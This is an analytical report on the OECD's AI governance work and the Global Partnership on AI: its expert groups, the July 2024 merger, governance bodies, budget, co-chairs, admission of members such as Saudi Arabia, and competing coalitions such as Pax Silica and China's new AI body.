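Co-chairs are harder to identify than staff because the OECD began merging its network with GPAI's experts and re-forming the groups after July 2024. The names below are the latest available for each group, and none is confirmed for late 2026.

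| Expert group | Subject | Co-chairs and date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | Long-term benefits and risks | Russell, Rossi and Schönstein (June 2024) |
| AI Incidents | Common definitions and reporting of incidents | Marko Grobelnik, Irina Orssich and Mark Latonero (before the EU adopted the AI Act) |
| AI Risk and Accountability | Making risk-management frameworks compatible | Sebastian Hallensleben, with any others unconfirmed (June 2024) |
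| AI Compute and Climate | Computing capacity and its environmental effects | Unconfirmed |
| AI, Data and Privacy | Data governance and privacy | Unconfirmed |
| AI Index | Indicators for the OECD.AI Index | Unconfirmed |

Russell and Rossi were still chairing AI Futures in November 2024, according to Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, an attendee's account. The names for the AI Incidents expert group come from ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller joins OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Incidents*. Grobelnik and Orssich both sat on the 2018 expert group, so they advised on the principles and later on how to apply them.

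### Do the staff lead by choosing what to measure?

The Secretariat has no vote, but a ministry that wants to know how it compares with others will look at what the OECD measures. In 2025 Perset spoke of more than 250 indicators of AI maturity. The Index has 28, some of them new. Whoever chooses those 28 and their weights influences which weaknesses a finance minister hears about.

The Toolkit is a clearer example, because seemingly technical decisions by the staff determine whether a government using it thinks first about computing capacity or about human rights. An early version of the questionnaire followed the AI Principles. The team replaced that structure with the six practical areas because officials in workshops and interviews did not want a compliance audit or a ranking, and because it was often unclear which principle a policy belonged under. The staff also write the prompts that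 define each policy area for the search system.

Still, governments set most of the boundaries. The Working Party's mandate includes supervising the Observatory's measurement work, and delegates discussed versions of the Index paper in the Working Party and the Digital Policy Committee. Ministers initiated the Toolkit at their 2025 meeting, and the G7 asked for the Hiroshima framework. Delegates' comments also changed details. One European delegate objected that yes-or-no answers were too crude for questions about governance, and the Toolkit now has four options. Governments can also leave the survey blank.

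Outside funding can also influence which projects go ahead first. A grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private philanthropy, supported the Index paper, though nothing suggests that the foundation chose the indicators.

The claim is therefore only partly right. The staff have considerable freedom over form and detail, but governments usually choose or approve the subjects. The staff have most influence over decisions that look too technical for delegates to argue about, which often include how to weight an index.

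### What the evidence of implementation is worth

The OECD's strongest evidence that governments act on the principles is the spread of national AI strategies. Only a few countries had one in 2017. By early 2024, 41 of the 46 Adherents did, and three more were writing theirs. In its 2024 report to the Council, the OECD compared the strategies with the principles and found a close match, especially on inclusive growth, research and skills.

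The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any government that writes an AI strategy will promise growth, research and training, whether or not it has read the Recommendation. Some strategies are also older than the principles, and governments were reporting on themselves, so they had an incentive to list as many policies as possible.

The January 2024 figures allow a rough comparison with countries that have not adhered to the Recommendation. The Adherents and the EU reported an average of about 18 initiatives each, while the other 23 jurisdictions reported about seven. But most Adherents are rich countries with large civil services and long experience of answering OECD surveys, which could explain the whole gap.

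Direct statements from governments are better evidence. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies drew on the principles, and Japan cited the principles in major government initiatives. These statements show that officials used the principles, but not what they would have done without them.

There is even less evidence of results. The OECD noted in the same report that few governments had set up ways to monitor and evaluate their strategies, though Canada was an exception. In an OECD (2026) blog post, a Costa Rican contributor to the Toolkit's launch expected to have concrete cases within a year of the tool moving a country "from principle to practice". To be convincing, such a case would have to include what the government was already planning before its officials opened the questionnaire.

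## The Global Partnership on AI and its merger with the OECD's work

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate initiative with a secretariat at the OECD. In July 2024, GPAI and the OECD merged their AI work under the GPAI name. The merger gave governments outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, a formal say in much of the OECD's AI work. It also means experts need governments' approval to publish under the GPAI name.

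### GPAI from 2020 to 2024

France and Canada announced the initiative in 2019. Its main political sponsors were the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. Its founding members, on 15 June 2020, were the European Union and fourteen countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these countries, only India and Singapore were outside the OECD.

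According to the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders wanted GPAI to guide the responsible development and use of AI, and they took their shared values from the OECD's AI Recommendation. *Serbia to chair Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a short article from the digital policy project CADE, later described GPAI's main aim more ambitiously, as setting global standards and regulations. The OECD (2024) described the aim as bringing policymakers and leading AI experts together to close the gap between theory and practice, which is closer to how GPAI was set up.

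GPAI had a ministerial council, an executive council and a small steering committee of governments. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Publicly funded centres in Montreal and Paris supported them, and a third later opened in Tokyo.

Each country that chaired the partnership served for three years, first as incoming chair, then as lead chair, then as outgoing chair. When ministers met in New Delhi in July 2024, Jitin Prasada of India was lead chair. Hiroshi Yoshida represented Japan, the outgoing chair, and Jelena Begović represented Serbia, the incoming chair, according to the Indian government release *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (Press Information Bureau, 2024).

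### How the members chose the OECD

GPAI's secretariat worked at the OECD under a memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members tried and failed to negotiate a replacement that year. They extended the old arrangement to 30 June 2024 and asked a working group of 18 members to find a lasting solution.

GPAI (2024) set out the result in a concept note dated 26 June. The working group met five times between January and May and offered two options. GPAI could keep its existing governance and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or create a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The executive council chose the joint body on 7 March. It asked for a design that kept GPAI's identity, included a wide range of countries, served the members and made it easy to work with experts.

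Members had discussed the options for months, but the last steps were quick. The executive council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, after which silence would count as approval. The hosting arrangement for GPAI's secretariat ran out two days later, so a minister who delayed the merger over serious doubts would have left the secretariat without a settled home.

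GPAI's secretariat, already hosted by the OECD, also wrote the concept note at the members' request. Its staff therefore drafted the plan that kept the secretariat at the OECD. The members had made the basic choice in March, so this is not evidence that staff engineered the result, but the note does not estimate what the alternative would cost.

Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July. In their declaration, they recalled that members had promised in 2023 to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity", but also announced an integrated partnership with the OECD (GPAI, 2024). The Australian government described the decision as integrating GPAI "into the OECD structure", which is a fair description, since GPAI's staff, money and rules now come from the OECD. Ministers meeting in Belgrade that December confirmed that the partnership was still called GPAI "to remove any ongoing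 uncertainty" (GPAI, 2024).

### The bodies of the merged partnership

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from all members, with senior representatives of business, trade unions, civil society, the technical community and the three centres | Sets the general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| Plenary | Delegates from all members, with outside groups as observers | Approves reports, the work programme and new members |
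| Steering Group | Some member governments, the EU, outside groups, the centres and the experts' co-chairs | Prepares proposals between Plenary meetings but decides nothing |
| Expert community | More than 500 specialists | Advises, contributes to drafts and tests ideas in practical projects |
| Secretariat | OECD staff | Writes drafts, organises meetings and carries out the work programme |

The GPAI Council is separate from the OECD Council. It can issue declarations about GPAI's work, but it cannot amend the AI Principles.

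The Plenary holds most of the power. It meets at least twice a year and decides by consensus. When members want a report, the Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and sends it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comments. The Secretariat then writes the full report, again consulting the experts, and submits it to the Plenary. Unless any government objects, the report is published with both the GPAI and OECD logos.

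### How equal is "equal footing"?

When the merger took effect, the partnership had 44 member countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Under the concept note, all of them are to have an "equal footing" in discussions, decisions, the work programme and the admission of new members, whether or not they belong to the OECD. The note also mentions arrangements to let citizens of every member country apply for Secretariat jobs that support the partnership.

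Countries outside the OECD have real power in the Plenary. Senegal, for example, can block a report just as the United States can, and three non-OECD countries have already served as co-chairs.

GPAI works under the OECD's rules of procedure, financial regulations and data protection rules, which limit its Plenary. Members can agree on some of their own working methods, but the six member countries outside the OECD had no vote in making the OECD's rules.

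The budget process is a bigger limit. The partnership approves its own budget, which then becomes part of the OECD's overall budget, approved by the OECD Council. India can therefore object to a spending plan in the Plenary, but it has no seat on the Council, which makes the final decision.

Members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget pay GPAI €20,000 a year. Before the merger, each GPAI member contributed €54,000 towards the secretariat, so membership is now much cheaper for a country such as Senegal. The merger also made GPAI dependent on OECD members. Even if all eight members now outside the OECD pay the fee, they provide €160,000 a year, slightly less than three members used to contribute, and the OECD's core budget has to cover most of the rest.

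Before the merger, GPAI had 29 member countries, according to the Australian government. The countries that joined in July 2024 were all OECD members that had stayed out of GPAI, so the share of countries from outside the OECD fell from about a fifth to about a seventh. This matters less under consensus than it would under majority voting, but it affects the assumptions most delegates bring to a meeting.

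Under consensus, a reference can be dropped even if the same ministers' forum accepted it a few months earlier. In New Delhi, ministers reaffirmed their commitment to both the OECD's AI Recommendation and the *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. At the Belgrade meeting five months later, someone suggested mentioning the UNESCO text again, but the members did not all agree and the chair left it out, according to the summary record by GPAI (2025). The final declaration refers repeatedly to the OECD's principles and never to UNESCO's. The record does not identify who objected, so the episode cannot show that OECD members overruled the others.

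### The co-chairs since July 2024

The old rota for the chair ended with the merger. Each year the Plenary now chooses one country as chair or two as co-chairs, and they also lead the Council and the Steering Group. Ministers usually represent these countries in the Council, while officials can do the work between ministerial meetings.

| Period | Co-chairs | People who represented them |
|---|---|---|
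| July to December 2024 | India and Slovakia | Abhishek Singh and Juraj Čorba |
| 2025 | Serbia and Slovakia | Jelena Begović and Ivan Ivančin, at the December 2024 Council |
| 2026 | South Korea and Singapore | Bae Kyunghoon and Josephine Teo |
| 2027 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

A speaker biography from the National Center for APEC, an American business association, lists Singh and Čorba together as co-chairs of GPAI's bodies. Slovakia held the co-chair role in 2024 because Čorba chaired the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance. It kept the role in 2025 alongside Serbia, whose science minister, Begović, chaired the December 2024 Council meeting. Ivančin, a state secretary at Slovakia's informatisation ministry, spoke for Slovakia at that meeting.

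Each pair so far has included one OECD member and one non-member. The concept note does not require this, so the pattern is some of the better evidence that governments take equal footing seriously.

It is unclear whether the partnership held the summit it had planned for Bratislava in November 2025. In Belgrade, ministers agreed to meet next in Bratislava. Slovakia told other EU governments in May 2025 that it would host a GPAI summit there on 25 and 26 November, with a ministerial Council and a "Bratislava Declaration", according to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). Bratislava did host an AI forum that week, but an account by Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, lists a high-level AI summit and two education meetings without mentioning GPAI. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* has no entry after Belgrade.

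The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during India's AI Impact Summit. Bae, South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, and Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, co-chaired it. They issued a summary in their own names instead of a declaration by all members. Such a summary is easier to produce because ministers do not have to negotiate every line, but it commits them to less.

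GPAI (2026) summarises the merged body's priorities, which include the Policy Navigator, the Hiroshima reporting framework, the AI Policy Toolkit and a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, all run by the OECD. Work on agriculture and practical pilots by the three centres look more like the old GPAI. Governments outside the OECD now help to direct the OECD's projects, but GPAI has few large projects that an outsider could distinguish from the OECD's.

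### Malta, Saudi Arabia and the entry conditions

By July 2026 GPAI had 46 member countries and the EU. The two additions since the merger, Malta and Saudi Arabia, joined in February 2026. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets three conditions for new members, apart from the annual fee:

- The country must adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation.
- It must show that it plays an active part, at home and abroad, in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights".
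- It must be able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute.

The first condition is stricter for newcomers than it was for some existing members. India, Senegal and Serbia were not Adherents in December 2023, but they entered the merged partnership because GPAI's old terms of reference contained principles copied word for word from the OECD's.

Malta was an easy case because it was already an Adherent and, as an EU member, has to apply the EU's AI Act. Saudi Arabia is a much harder test of the second condition. It is an absolute monarchy whose courts have imprisoned people for social media posts, and it was not yet an Adherent in December 2023.

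The wording leaves room for Saudi Arabia to qualify because it covers a country's role in advancing responsible AI and does not directly cover whether the country respects human rights in general. A government could cite its ethics guidelines, its conferences and its support for international statements. Members judge the application form themselves and decide by consensus, so each of the 44 existing member countries either accepted Saudi Arabia's case or chose not to block it. In their summary, the co-chairs welcome both countries as a sign of growing interest in GPAI but do not explain how either met the conditions.

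Saudi Arabia's entry is therefore good evidence that the human rights condition does not exclude governments with poor records. The condition may still be useful if members question Saudi Arabia about its use of AI in later meetings. Members must continue to satisfy the conditions after they join, though the OECD's page describes no procedure for suspending a member that no longer does.

Adhering to the Recommendation does not by itself make a country a member. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine were Adherents by December 2023, but none was on the July 2026 list. Croatia was not on it either, although its justice and digital minister had attended a meeting about joining, according to the Croatian government's *Minister Habijan attends meeting on joining Global Partnership for Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

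In New Delhi in 2024, ministers said they wanted more countries to join, particularly low- and middle-income ones. The first two countries to join after that were both high-income, and Senegal was still the only African member in July 2026.

### What the merger did to the experts' independence

The practical case for the merger is strong. GPAI and the OECD had separate expert networks working on similar subjects, often for the same governments. GPAI's place at the OECD also depended on a memorandum that its members had failed to replace. GPAI is now funded through the OECD's ordinary budget, so it no longer needs a special agreement to pay its staff. An independent secretariat would have had to find a new host and new funding within months.

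The main drawback of the merger is that the experts are less independent. The co-chairs of the expert groups and the three centres attend the Plenary as observers, so they can speak but cannot take part in decisions. Experts can publish under the GPAI name only if the Plenary approves the work by consensus.

The concept note provides a second route for work that governments have not approved. For example, experts who wanted to publish a critical study of how member governments use facial recognition could use an "affiliated" brand, with a logo that links the study to GPAI but distinguishes it from official work. They would first have to tell the Secretariat, and members would have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand. The partnership's budget would not pay for any of the work.

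The note gives members a right to comment on such a study and does not mention a veto. But the experts would need money from somewhere else. The centres are an obvious source, but the governments of Canada, France and Japan fund them, and a centre would find it awkward to support a study that embarrassed its own government.

Experts did gain some access in return. Their co-chairs and the centres sit on the Steering Group, where they can propose projects and agenda items every month or so. Approval by 46 governments also makes a report more likely to reach the officials who write AI policy.

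Whether this is a good exchange depends on GPAI's purpose. If it exists to help ministries carry out policies they already support, the experts lose little by working through governments. If it is also supposed to warn governments about problems they would rather ignore, the approval rule is a serious weakness, because the governments with the most reason to object can keep the GPAI name off the warning. A separate brand helps only if journalists and officials pay attention to it.

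### The United States and the competing coalitions

The United States helped to found GPAI and was still on the OECD's list of members in July 2026. Like any other member, it can block a report or a new applicant. As an OECD member, it also contributes to the core budget that pays for most of the Secretariat's work.

Since 2025 the Trump administration has put visible effort into its own coalition, Pax Silica, which deals with AI, advanced manufacturing and economic security. Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, reported new American initiatives to enlarge it in June 2026. By then it had 24 member countries, and 35 had endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

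Before the February 2026 Council, Bae also met Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. They discussed the two countries' AI policies and a bilateral technology agreement, DigitalToday reported.

These facts are consistent with the US government staying in the OECD's forum while pursuing its main aims elsewhere, but they are weak evidence of the government's view of GPAI. Staying on a membership list takes little effort, and a country that wants secure chip supplies can still value common definitions and policy data.

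China has also sponsored a competing organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The signatories included ten African countries, while GPAI had one African member. Brazil and Serbia, both GPAI members, also signed, and Serbia had co-chaired GPAI the year before.

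Singapore may face the same choice while it is still co-chair. It had been invited to take part in the Chinese-backed organisation and would consider the invitation alongside its other international commitments, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026), a September report from parliament. GPAI's published entry conditions do not prevent a member from joining both.
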